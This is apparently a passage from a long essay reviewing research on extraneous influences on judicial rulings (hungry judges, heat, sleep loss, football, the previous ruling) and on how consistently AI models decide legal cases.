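Surveys suggested that nobody involved knew about the pattern. Twenty-three lawyers rated a prisoner's place in the order of cases as one of the least important influences on the ruling. The researchers described three possible patterns to 16 board members. Fifteen thought order made no difference, one thought later prisoners did better, and none chose the pattern found in the data.

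The surveys are evidence that lawyers were not competing for early places, but the order of cases can favour some prisoners without anyone intending it. It is also odd that experienced board members had not noticed a fall to almost zero. Danziger and colleagues explained that most prisoners did not face so large a fall. Their graph covers the first 95% of the cases in each session. If it covered only the first 80%, the fall would be around 45 percentage points instead of 65.

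*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes how Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon challenged the study in the same journal. They reanalysed the data, collected more of their own, and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge. They learned that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session. In their data, about a third of prisoners had no lawyer. These prisoners won 15% of the time, while prisoners with a lawyer won 35% of the time. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

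Together, these habits could produce a pattern like the one in the graph. For each prison, the board would hear prisoners with lawyers first and those without lawyers last, then take its break before starting on the next prison. But lawyers alone can't explain a fall of 65 points. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's figures imply a fall of only 20 points.

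In their published reply, the original researchers denied that the boards ordered cases by prison and said that lawyers with several clients were too rare to matter. They also added legal representation to their regressions and reported that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings. Chatziathanasiou finds this inconclusive because the researchers knew which prison the prisoners came from on only five of the 50 days, and did not say whether the effect shrank once they allowed for lawyers. Their original explanation, that case order depended on when lawyers arrived, also doesn't account for when boards heard prisoners without lawyers.

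### A judge who plans her breaks

Even with cases in random order, favourable rulings could become rarer towards the end of a session without the judge being hungry or tired. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed how this could happen because favourable rulings tend to take longer. Suppose a judge wants to take a break in five minutes. She hasn't read the next file, but it looks thick, so she leaves it until afterwards. In this way she postpones more of the cases that would end in release. The last cases before a break are then mostly quick refusals, and the first case after it is more likely than usual to end in release.

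Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order to find out how large this effect could be. As in the Israeli data, 36% of cases were favourable, and favourable cases averaged 7.37 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.21. The judge worked in 60-minute sessions, and any case that would have overrun became the first case of the next session. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones. Since most cases were also unfavourable to begin with, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favourable. In the simulation, the favourable rate started at about 45% and fell towards zero in the latest positions.

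Leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session made the simulated drop larger. Danziger and colleagues left these cases out of their graph because few sessions were long enough to contain cases that late. But a long case is more likely to be the one that reaches the time limit, so the cut removes more favourable cases than unfavourable ones.

The simulated judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, and the real judges may not have had one. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge who stopped when her time ran out, and the slope disappeared. It came back when he left out the last 5% of cases and made each ruling slightly resemble the one before, but the drop was only about 15 points.

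Glöckner concluded that planning could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, or between about a quarter and 70% of the drop in the original graph. The upper figure is probably too high, because it comes from a simulation in which the lengths of each kind of case had a standard deviation of two minutes. The real figure was about five, so long and short cases were much easier to separate in the simulation than in the actual hearings. He also tried a more realistic distribution, in which a few cases take very long, and found a similar general pattern. But the settings he gives for it imply that a favourable case is always at least 60% as likely to fit in the remaining time as an unfavourable one. The favourable rate should then stay above about 25%, except by chance or because of the 5% cut.

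Glöckner acknowledges other gaps in his explanation. It doesn't easily account for the high rate at the start of the day, because a judge would rarely carry a case over from the day before. He thinks the order of the cases, or a real effect of fatigue, may explain the rest.

### Too large for hunger

According to Glöckner, a fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to a standardised effect size of 1.96, or almost two standard deviations. Laboratory experiments on mental depletion find much smaller effects. When 23 laboratories jointly repeated one such experiment with 2,142 people, the effect was 0.04 and not distinguishable from zero.

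In *Impossibly hungry judges* (2017), the psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that the effect is too large for hunger to explain. He compares it to the difference in height between Dutch men and women aged 21, about 13 centimetres. If hunger had such a large effect on people's minds, he argues, everybody would already know about it. Schools would not teach just before lunch, doctors would not schedule surgery then, and driving at that hour would be illegal. He also points out that people tend to feel drowsy after lunch, when these judges were supposedly at their best.

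This is a strong argument against hunger explaining the whole drop, but not against hunger having a smaller effect. The estimate also depends heavily on the last few cases in each session. If the favourable rate falls from 65% to only 20%, the same conversion gives an effect size of about 1.1, which is still very large for a psychological effect. The pattern may also be real but have a cause other than hunger, such as the order in which the boards heard the cases.

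Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, used the original 1,112 rulings to test depletion more directly. They found the same decline within sessions. They reasoned that if granting parole takes more effort than refusing it, a judge who has granted several requests should be more depleted than one who has refused as many, and so less likely to grant the next. But after allowing for the general decline, they found that judges were more likely to grant a request if they had already granted more in that session.

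Pooling different judges can create a false result of this kind, so they also looked at each judge separately. The theory predicted a decline within sessions, a recovery after breaks, and fewer grants after earlier grants. Only one of the eight judges fitted all three predictions, and two clearly contradicted the theory. The evidence on the other five was inconclusive, partly because there were too few rulings per judge.

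If tiredness did make these judges stricter, it probably didn't do so in the way depletion theory describes. Daljord and colleagues think a more general kind of fatigue could still explain the decline. This explanation is hard to test, though, because a tired judge who thinks less carefully could become either stricter or more lenient.

Runs of similar rulings would also occur if the boards heard similar cases one after another, for example several clients of the same good lawyer. Daljord and colleagues assumed that the order was random and found no clear evidence against this in the recorded facts. But they warned that something unrecorded might have affected both the order and the rulings.

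### New data from the same boards

The most informative evidence comes from a second set of Israeli rulings. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), a revision of a 2020 paper, reports a similar but weaker pattern. Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2011 study, so it is not an independent replication. But they collected new data from the same setting, including which prisoners had lawyers, and tested the critics' explanations in detail.

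The researchers started with 2,360 cases from 2005, 2006 and 2008. They removed 779 cases that the board had postponed for administrative reasons, as well as requests that did not concern new parole applications and cases that the lawyer and the prosecution had settled in advance. They also excluded prisoners sentenced to more than eight years. This left 804 rulings, 58% of them favourable.

| | Danziger and colleagues | Meier and colleagues |
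|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 1,112 on 50 days | 804 on 82 days |
| Postponed cases | Counted as rejections | Left out of the main analysis |
| Cases in the graph | First 95% of each session | All |
| Favourable rate, start to end of a session | About 65% to nearly zero | About 60% to 30% |

In the raw data, the chance of parole fell by 2.1 percentage points with each place further from the last break. The drop was 1.4 points per place after Meier and colleagues controlled for the judge, the session, the day of the week, the lawyer's presence, and facts about the prisoner such as his crime, record, sentence and behaviour in prison. At that rate, a prisoner in tenth place would have a chance about 12 points lower than a similar prisoner in first place. If the chance in first place is 60%, the difference is an effect size of roughly 0.3 by Glöckner's conversion, so Lakens's objection is much weaker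 here.

These controls removed about a third of the slope, but they should have made little difference if the boards had heard prisoners in random order. Some of the reduction may be due to chance, but it suggests that prisoners heard early had somewhat better cases, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had argued.

They were certainly right about lawyers. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later. Prisoners with lawyers were 18 points more likely to get parole, even after controlling for the other recorded facts. Multiplying the two figures suggests that lawyers account for only about three points of the advantage of being heard early. After controls, the first three prisoners still had an advantage of about 12 points. The chance of parole also declined over a session when prisoners with lawyers and those without were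 looked at separately.

Grouping by prison doesn't seem to explain the decline either. Controlling for the prison, when the researchers knew it, hardly changed the slope. When they compared only prisoners who appeared before the same judge in the same session, the decline was about 1.7 points per place, slightly steeper than in the main analysis.

Meier and colleagues also looked for signs that judges were planning their breaks. If judges had saved long cases until after a break, cases at the start of a session should have taken longer than those at the end, but the length of cases hardly changed over a session. Leaving out the last case of every session, or every case in its last five minutes, made little difference to the slope. The slope shrank when they left out the first three cases, or the last three, but it did not disappear.

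Postponements also became more common later in a session. When the researchers added postponed cases to the sample and counted them as refusals, the slope steepened only from 1.4 to 1.6 points, so the 2011 study's treatment of postponements is unlikely to be the main reason for its much larger drop. The researchers suggest that the 2011 study's exclusion of the last 5% of cases may be part of the reason, which fits Glöckner's simulations.

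The main remaining doubt is about differences that the files did not record, such as other charges pending against a prisoner and some of the experts' opinions. Meier and colleagues estimate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole slope. This is reassuring only if the recorded facts are a good guide to the unrecorded ones.

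The two papers also differ on how the order of cases arose. The 2011 study attributed it mainly to when the lawyers arrived. According to the later paper, officials said that the prison service set the order at random and that traffic sometimes changed it. A random list would not put prisoners with lawyers first, so something else must also have affected the order.

A prisoner's place in the session probably had some effect on his chances, but far less than the graph from 2011 suggests. Nobody has shown that food contributed to the effect. A judge who has gone a long time without eating has usually also decided many cases without a rest, and neither dataset can separate the two.

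### Early release and return to prison

Meier and colleagues used the effect of case order to study whether parole makes prisoners more or less likely to reoffend. Simply comparing paroled prisoners with those denied parole can't show this, because judges release the prisoners who seem least dangerous. But if a prisoner's place in the order is arbitrary and changes his chance of release, researchers can treat the order somewhat like a lottery.

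In their data, 42% of the prisoners had returned to prison by 2013. With the same controls, the chance of returning rose by 0.9 percentage points with each place further from the break. From this increase and the effect of the order on parole, they estimated that release cut the chance of returning by 64 points, and that each month off a sentence cut it by 8 points. These estimates apply to prisoners whose release depended on their place in the order. The difference is much smaller in a simple comparison, where 36.7% of those released early returned, against 49.9% of those who served their full terms.

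A reduction of 64 points is hard to believe, and the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 13 points to one of more than 100, which is impossible. The estimates also conflict with some other research the paper cites. After a mass pardon in Italy, each month of earlier release reduced reoffending by only 1.4% of its usual level. A study in the US state of Georgia found that a month less in prison slightly increased reoffending. Meier and colleagues reply that the Italian study followed people for only seven months, and that studies of electronic monitoring as an alternative to prison have also found large reductions.

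Another possible explanation, which would undermine the whole analysis, is that prisoners who came late in a session were more dangerous in ways the files did not record. Judges would then release fewer of them, and more of them would reoffend, even if their place in the order had no effect on the judge. Apart from the lawyers, the recorded facts give little sign of such a difference, but they can't rule it out. The result on reoffending is therefore some reason to doubt that the order was arbitrary, and so to be less confident that it affected the judges.

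### "Hungry judges" as an argument for AI

The original study became a standard example in debates about AI in courts. By October 2021 it had 1,415 citations on Google Scholar, according to Chatziathanasiou, who found it mentioned in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces about AI and law. Writers often cite it to answer criticism of programs such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics worry that such programs may disadvantage certain groups, that outsiders can't inspect commercial software, and that judges may rely on it too much. Defenders reply that judges are biased too. The economist Jennifer Doleac made this argument in 2017, giving the example that judges' decisions are far less favourable just before lunch.

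Chatziathanasiou objects that this misrepresents the problem the software is supposed to solve. If judges keep people in prison because it is nearly lunchtime, almost any program looks like an improvement, and its own risks seem less important. He calls this "problem gerrymandering", meaning selecting facts to make a favoured solution look necessary. He argues that if Israeli legislators had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, they would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem.

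He also worries about trust in the courts, which depend on public support to stay independent. Far-right populists in Germany have already used the study to demand harsher sentences and a "diet" for judges, meaning less funding.

Chatziathanasiou goes too far when he concludes that there is no hungry judge effect. Glöckner thought that planning explained only part of the drop, and the later data suggest that case order still has some effect, whether or not hunger is the cause. The objection to using the study as an argument for AI doesn't depend on there being no effect. If judges do become stricter as a session goes on, a court could require them to take more breaks, as Meier and colleagues suggest. It could also hear cases in a genuinely random order and check whether the prisoners heard last still do worse. Chatziathanasiou accepts that human bias may be a good reason to use automated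 aids in some cases, but wants better evidence of where judges go wrong before anyone decides where AI would help.

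## Heat, football, sleep and other irrelevant influences

The Israeli parole boards may have heard stronger cases first, which makes it hard to tell how much the judges' breaks mattered. Other researchers have used events that nobody in a courthouse controls, such as a hot day or a football result. They compare rulings made when the event happened with rulings made when it didn't. As with random assignment, this works only if the two groups of cases were alike on average.

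Courts schedule asylum hearings long in advance, when nobody knows how hot the day will be. Within one city and one month, the claims heard on hot days should therefore be about as strong as those heard on cool days. Researchers compare only hearings from the same city and month because July's claims may differ from January's for reasons unrelated to heat.

The comparison can still be misleading. Heat may affect which cases reach a ruling, for example if more applicants stay at home. It may also change how witnesses, lawyers or defendants behave, and the judge may simply be responding to that. Another problem is that a large number of rulings may cover only a few events. Federal judges all lose an hour's sleep on the same spring night, so twelve years of data contain over 600,000 sentences but only twelve of those nights.

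### Hot days in immigration court

In *Temperature and Decisions*, Heyes and Saberian (2019) matched nearly 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000–2004 to local weather. They found that each extra 10°F lowered the chance of asylum by about 1.1 percentage points, even though the judges worked in air-conditioned buildings. The effect disappeared when they used the temperature of the day before or after instead, which seemed to support the finding.

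Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found several mistakes in the data. Seven courts had readings from distant cities. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had data from Arlington, Texas. Heyes and Saberian had averaged the weather from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. in Greenwich Mean Time, which starts in the middle of the night in New York. They had also lost every case from 2001, because they dropped cases without carbon monoxide readings. The estimate shrank as Spamann dealt with these problems:

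| Version of the analysis | Change in grant rate per extra 10°F |
|---|---|
| Original | −1.07 points |
| Weather from the right city and hours | −0.67 points |
| Nearby pollution readings only, keeping cases without them | −0.48 points |
| Official records, counting only judges' grants and denials | −0.39 points |
| The same for 1990–2019, using hearing dates | +0.30 points |

The estimate of −0.39 is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the original effect. The last estimate uses about 607,000 decisions and rules out an effect as large as the original in either direction.

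The original data also included claims that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned. Fischman counted such claims too, but one hot day is much less likely than a strict judge to make applicants give up. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, points out that including these claims should have made any effect of heat on judges look smaller. Judges had granted or denied asylum in only about half the cases. If heat affected only those rulings, removing the other cases should have nearly doubled the estimate. Instead, the estimate fell by a fifth, so part of the original pattern probably came from cases that no judge had decided.

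Another problem is that Heyes and Saberian dated each case by the day the judge formally completed it, which is often later than the hearing. Spamann suggested to Roodman that a judge who hates refusing people to their face may issue her refusals later in writing, and may catch up on this work when it is too hot to go out. Refusals would then cluster on hot days even if the heat had not changed any decisions.

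Heyes and Saberian (2022) fixed some of these errors in their reply, *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, and described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". Their new estimate was a fall of 0.97 points. But they had also left out Chinese applicants, who made up a quarter of the cases. When Spamann included them, the estimate was a fall of 0.37 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

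Heyes and Saberian justified excluding Chinese applicants on the grounds that many relied on a special law for people fleeing forced abortion or sterilisation, and that these claims had different criteria and clearer evidence. Roodman takes this to mean that judges had less discretion, so heat had less chance to influence them. But New York's judges disagreed about Chinese claims as widely as about others. And when Roodman applied Heyes and Saberian's method to Chinese applicants alone, judges appeared much *more* generous on hot days. If they had little discretion, heat should have made little difference either way. Roodman sided with Spamann. Heyes and Saberian accept that their result does not extend to the decades before and after.

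They had also reported that a California board granted parole less often on hot days in 2012–2015. Correcting errors increased the estimated drop from 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points per 10°F. But in data for 2016–2019, Roodman found a drop of only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8. Spamann found no effect of temperature on federal criminal sentences, and his estimates rule out a change of more than about a third of a percentage point in the chance of prison.

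Results from other places conflict. Evans and Siminski found essentially no effect of heat on criminal cases in New South Wales. Behrer and Bolotnyy's *Heat and law enforcement* reports that Texas judges dismissed fewer cases and imposed longer sentences and higher fines on hot days. Craigie and colleagues' *Temperature and convictions* (2023) reports more convictions on hot days in India, but the researchers can't tell whether the heat affected judges or the witnesses, defendants and prosecutors. Roodman notes that the Texas and Indian results have not had the same scrutiny as the asylum result.

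### The Monday after the clocks change

When the clocks go forward in spring, Saturday night is an hour shorter. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017), in *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, compared US federal sentences on the following Monday with those on the Mondays a week earlier and a week later. In data for 1992–2003, they found that sentences were about 5% longer on the Mondays after the clock change, a difference they calculated would arise by chance only one time in 200.

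Sleep loss might be expected to affect sentencing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences* cites evidence that people who lack sleep find it harder to weigh risks and control their emotions.

Spamann (2018), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, found that Cho and colleagues reported results from a statistical model other than the one they described. The model they described was better in theory but gave no significant effect. Even in the model they used, the effect became much smaller and lost significance once Spamann accounted for the judge's choice of whether to impose prison at all.

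That choice matters because a judge can be harsh in whom she imprisons and in how long she imprisons them. Suppose she would normally give five offenders one month each and five others 60 months each, an average of 30.5 months. If she gives the first five probation one Monday instead, the average prison term nearly doubles to 60 months, although she has become more lenient. In an earlier draft, Spamann (2017) reports that the two kinds of harshness moved in opposite directions on sleepy Mondays.

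Cho and colleagues had acknowledged in a note that the effect was not significant without their control variables. This is a warning sign that the cases on the three Mondays may not have been alike, though it does not prove a mistake. Spamann's most damaging evidence is that he found no trace of the effect in later years, from 2004 to 2016. According to the draft, sentences on sleepy Mondays in those years were shorter on average.

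### Errors, choices and luck

Careless data handling usually hides real effects. If a court is matched with another city's weather data, its recorded temperatures are partly random, which should make the link between heat and rulings look weaker. It therefore seems odd that correcting the errors shrank the heat effect.

Roodman's explanation is "filtration", his term for any process that favours striking results between the first analysis and publication. Researchers have more reason to look for mistakes when they find nothing than when they find something exciting. Each error or debatable choice creates a slightly different analysis, and one of the many possible analyses may show a large effect by luck. This can happen without dishonesty. Heyes himself has studied how common the problem is in economics.

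The number of possible tests makes a chance finding more likely. Heyes and Saberian's analysis had six measures of weather and three of pollution. In earlier work on share prices and baseball umpires, they and their colleagues had treated pollution as the possible cause and temperature as a control. If nine independent measures all had no effect, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test of significance. This alone can't explain the original heat estimate, which was almost four standard errors from zero. But the corrected estimate was only about two standard errors from zero, and it also depended on leaving out the Chinese applicants.

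Roodman recalls a 1957 demonstration in which the biologist LaMont Cole generated random numbers and treated them as hourly measurements of a unicorn's metabolism. The numbers showed no clear daily cycle. Cole then used the moon to justify switching to a 23-hour day, and a stronger cycle appeared.

Researchers can also choose from an almost unlimited number of irrelevant events to test. Meier and colleagues cite reports that judges rule more harshly after terrorist attacks and give longer sentences to defendants who share their first initial. If other researchers tested similar ideas and found no effect, their results may never have been published. Evans and Siminski did publish their null result from Australia, in the *Series of Unsurprising Results in Economics*. Selective publication also benefits critics. Roodman thinks Spamann's comment on the heat study was probably published partly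 because it found no effect.

Later data are a good protection against mistaking chance patterns for real effects, because a pattern that arose by luck in one period is unlikely to recur in the next. The asylum heat effect, the California parole effect and the clock-change effect did not recur in later data.

### Unexpected football defeats

*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) examines juvenile courts in Louisiana, where the Louisiana State University (LSU) football team is hugely popular. An unexpected defeat should be more upsetting than an expected one, so the researchers used the betting market to measure expectations. Between 1996 and 2012, LSU was favoured by at least four points in 122 Saturday games and lost 14 of them.

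The sample was 9,234 juvenile first-time offenders whom 209 judges sentenced in the weeks after a Saturday game or a Saturday off. In the week after one of the 14 upset defeats, sentences were 32 days longer than they would have been after a win. The average sentence was 514 days, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 6 to 58 days. Unexpected wins and defeats in close games had no clear effect. The upset defeats didn't change the chance that a judge would place a juvenile in custody. About 73% of the sample got probation, so for most of these juveniles a longer sentence meant more time under supervision, not in custody.

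Without controls for the judge, the juvenile and the offence, Eren and Mocan's estimate was similar, at 34 days, but less precise. It therefore looks more robust to the choice of controls than the clock-change result. The results of other prominent college teams had no effect, and neither did LSU games that had not yet been played.

Still, the result depends on 14 weekends. Eren and Mocan's figures imply that the courts sentenced about 56 juveniles in the week after an upset defeat, a third more than the 42 in the week after an expected win, so the cases may not have been alike. The team's results can't have caused the crimes, because cases took about two months to reach sentencing. The difference might arise because more of the upsets happened in years when the courts were busy, and Eren and Mocan controlled for the season and the week. But they had no records of juveniles found not guilty,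 so they couldn't check whether a defeat also affected convictions.

The best evidence that the judges' own feelings mattered comes from their education. After an upset defeat, judges with a bachelor's degree from LSU gave sentences 72 days longer, compared with only 11 days longer for other judges. If the two groups' estimates are independent, this difference is borderline statistically significant. A law degree from LSU made no significant difference. Eren and Mocan suggest this is because undergraduates are younger and more impressionable. That is plausible, but they would presumably also have counted an effect in both groups as evidence for their hypothesis.

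They also found that the effect fell mostly on Black juveniles, whose sentences were 43 days longer, compared with 5 days longer for white juveniles. The difference between these two figures was significant only at the 10% level. They divided the sample in at least eight ways, including by the importance of the game, the type of offence and the judge's gender, so a few such differences could easily arise by chance. The ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds* reports figures from an earlier draft. The overall effect in that draft was 35 days, close to the published figure, but the effect of an upset when LSU was ranked in the top ten was 63 days, compared with 50 in the published article.

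*Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning* (Chen and Loecher, 2025) provides some support from different courts and professional football, using 1.5 million decisions over three decades. Immigration judges granted 1.4 percentage points more asylum claims on the day after their city's team won than after it lost. Federal trial judges were 0.6 percentage points less likely to send offenders to prison after a win, but they gave 5% longer probation terms. The effect on trial judges appeared only among those born in the same state, which fits the idea that they cared about the team.

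This does not replicate the Louisiana result, because the courts, teams and outcomes all differ. Chen and Loecher also report that bad weather has the opposite effect to a win. That conflicts with Spamann's finding that temperature, rain, cloud and other weather together had no significant effect on asylum rulings or sentences. Either at least one of the analyses is missing something, or the answer depends on what counts as bad weather.

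### The previous ruling, Ramadan and birthdays

A judge's last decision may also influence the next one. In *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that US immigration judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous claim. They attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar results is unlikely to happen by chance. After granting two claims in a row, a judge may feel that a third strong claim is too unlikely, and look harder for reasons to refuse it.

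If the court grouped similar claims together, consecutive rulings would tend to be alike. That would hide the alternation Chen and colleagues found, so grouping can't easily explain it. They found the same pattern among loan officers and baseball umpires. But judges might alternate for other reasons, such as an informal quota or a wish to appear balanced. The Israeli parole judges showed the opposite pattern.

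*Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) uses roughly half a million criminal cases. Muslims who observe Ramadan don't eat or drink between dawn and sunset, so the length of the daily fast depends on the latitude and the season in which Ramadan falls. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily fast was longer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsher. But this doesn't show that hunger makes people merciful, because a longer fast may also strengthen the religious meaning of the month.

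Chen and Philippe found that judges in France and the United States were more lenient when it was the defendant's birthday. In France, sentences were around 5% shorter. Birthdays have a statistical advantage over football defeats or clock changes because they are spread across the year and differ between defendants, so one unusual week in court can't produce the whole result. But a birthday may affect rulings differently from a mood, because the judge can see the date of birth in the file and may deliberately decide to be kind.

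### Compared with the gap between judges

The effects of the previous ruling and of football on asylum claims probably have the best support, because both come from very large samples and researchers have found something similar in other settings. The birthday and Ramadan results also rest on many cases, but it is less clear what they show about how judges think. The Louisiana result is more fragile because it depends on so few defeats. Whether heat affects rulings in Texas and India remains an open question, but the original findings on heat in asylum cases and on clock changes have not held up.

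The better-supported effects are still much smaller than the differences between judges. Spamann calculates that the grant rates of immigration judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by over 20 percentage points, even after controlling for the city, the applicant's nationality and other factors.

| Irrelevant influence | Reported effect | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|
| City's football team won instead of lost (asylum) | 1.4 points | Over 20 points |
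| Judge granted the previous claim (asylum) | Up to 3.3 points | Over 20 points |
| Upset LSU defeat (juvenile sentences) | 32 days, or 6% of the average | About 4 to 6 months, or 11% to 17% of the average, in federal adult courts |

An asylum applicant's chances therefore depend far more on which judge she gets than on the previous night's football game. Heat would also matter far less than the judge, even by the original estimate, under which a day 30°F hotter than another in the same month would have lowered her chances by about three percentage points.

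The sentencing comparison is closer. Measured as a share of the average sentence, the football effect is a third to a half of the expected gap between two federal judges. But juvenile and federal courts are very different, and the football effect applies only to juveniles sentenced in the week after an upset. They made up 8% of the sample, which covers only the football season.

Many small influences could in principle add up. If immigration judges' grant rates follow a bell curve, a 20-point gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. If a football team is equally likely to win or lose, and grant rates differ by 1.4 points between the two results, the game contributes a standard deviation of 0.7 points. It would take about 450 independent influences of that size to create as much variation as the choice of judge.

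This calculation could still understate occasion noise, because average effects can hide changes in opposite directions. A home win might cheer up one judge and annoy a colleague who supports the visiting team, changing both judges' rulings but not necessarily the average. The most direct way to measure occasion noise would be to have the same judge decide the same case twice without remembering the first ruling, but real courts don't offer that opportunity.

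## How AI models decide legal cases

Unlike a judge, an AI model can decide the same case again without remembering its first ruling. Researchers can give it the same case a hundred times, reword the question, or give the case to a different model, and see which of these affects the ruling.

### Models that follow the rule

Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same four versions of the war-crimes appeal used to test federal judges. The judges had responded to the general's character and not to the precedent, but the precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and the sympathetic portrayal of the general did not. They then tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like a human judge, and none worked. GPT-4o followed precedent more faithfully than the judges did, but its rulings were not necessarily more correct, because the precedent was weak.

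In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with the 61 federal judges who had decided the car-accident claim. The researchers varied whether a rule or a standard applied, how sympathetic the parties were and where the accident happened, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* GPT-5 reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, according to passages from the paper that readers quoted on the discussion site Hacker News. Other models' results varied widely.

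Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may just be using the discretion it gives her. The South Dakota versions of the case used such a standard, so a perfect score on them shows only that GPT-5 always chose the answer the experimenters expected. The Wyoming rule gave judges no such discretion, so under that rule GPT-5 did better than the judges by any measure.

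The comparison may still be biased in GPT-5's favor. Klerman and Spamann published their experiment in 2024, so GPT-5's training data may have included a description of it. One Hacker News commenter also objected that federal judges usually leave technical questions like this to their clerks and may not have done such an analysis themselves for decades.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir tested formalism on a much larger scale, collecting about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where a legal rule conflicted with a just outcome. People tended to balance the two, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The models' answers also varied far less than people's.

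Katz and Zamir found that providing precedents made little difference to the models, although a precedent had strongly affected GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. Perhaps this is because the precedent in the appeal dealt with an open question of law, whereas the models in Katz and Zamir's study were already applying a clear rule. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers asked them to predict a judge's decision instead of deciding the case themselves. So they seem to have learned something about how judges depart from rules, but mostly don't use it when told to apply the law.

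Posner offered an explanation in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. This fits the war-crimes experiment, where the judges' written reasons never mentioned the general's character. A model that learned only from such reasons could not learn that his character mattered.

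Posner doesn't think formalism makes models better judges. He pointed out that law students are formalists too, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote Posner and Saran's suggestion that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. The suggestion is plausible when a rule produces an unjust result that its makers didn't foresee, but it is a poor defence of the judges in the war-crimes appeal, where the general's character was legally irrelevant.

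### Repeated runs, new wordings and different models

An AI model may answer the same legal question differently when someone asks it again, or when the wording changes in a way that makes no legal difference. Different models may also give different answers to the same question.

Variation between repeated runs is the closest equivalent to a judge's occasion noise. It arises because a model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured this variation on general grading tasks, in which models assess other models' answers. At a temperature of 1, a model agreed with itself 86% of the time over repeated trials, while different models agreed with each other 76% of the time. Human graders agreed 81% of the time in one earlier study and 66% in another.

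Models also seem to be inconsistent on legal questions. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) set the temperature to 0, which reduces randomness, and still found an average inconsistency of over 15% among 15 models. It also varied details of the cases, so chance may not explain all of the inconsistency. A court could reduce the random part by running a model many times and taking the majority ruling. But this wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as a model's tendency in the grading tasks to favor whichever answer came first.

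Changes in wording are harder to deal with, because no legal question has a single right wording. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models whether legal terms covered particular things in ordinary speech. All the models gave inconsistent answers across different versions of the question. Their answers correlated at best moderately with people's, most strongly for larger models trained to follow instructions. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein examined experiments by scholars who favour using models to interpret contracts and statutes, and found the results "brittle and frequently arbitrary". If answers depend on wording, a judge or lawyer who wants a particular result can keep rewording the question until the model gives it.

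*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) tested whether a model's final judgment changed with the order of the evidence or with a request for an interim judgment, neither of which affects what the evidence proves. GPT-4o's judgments shifted, and the newer GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Instructions designed to prevent these effects helped little and inconsistently. People show order effects too, so the models seem to have reproduced a human weakness.

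A model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a test of rewording needs to account for that variation. If a model agrees with itself 90% of the time on an identical question and 88% of the time across two wordings, rewording has reduced agreement by only two percentage points, even though the answers to the two wordings differ 12% of the time. *JudgeSense* (2026) made this correction for 25 models on 880 general grading items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task, and on two of them the reduction met the study's own threshold for practical importance. Few of the legal tests separate the two kinds of variation this carefully.

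Models can differ greatly in their legal advice. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes a test in which models advised someone considering breaking a contract. On the same facts, GPT-5 advised a breach 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Each model almost always gave the same advice, although lawyers have argued about the question for more than a century. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that a contract only obliges someone to perform or pay damages, while others think that breaking a promise is wrong even if one pays.

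The gap between the two models is wider than the gap between Miami's strictest and most lenient judges on Colombian asylum claims. But the models were giving advice rather than ruling, and one set of facts on a famously disputed question may not be typical. Even so, a model's consistency over repeated runs is a poor guide to whether another model would give the same answer.

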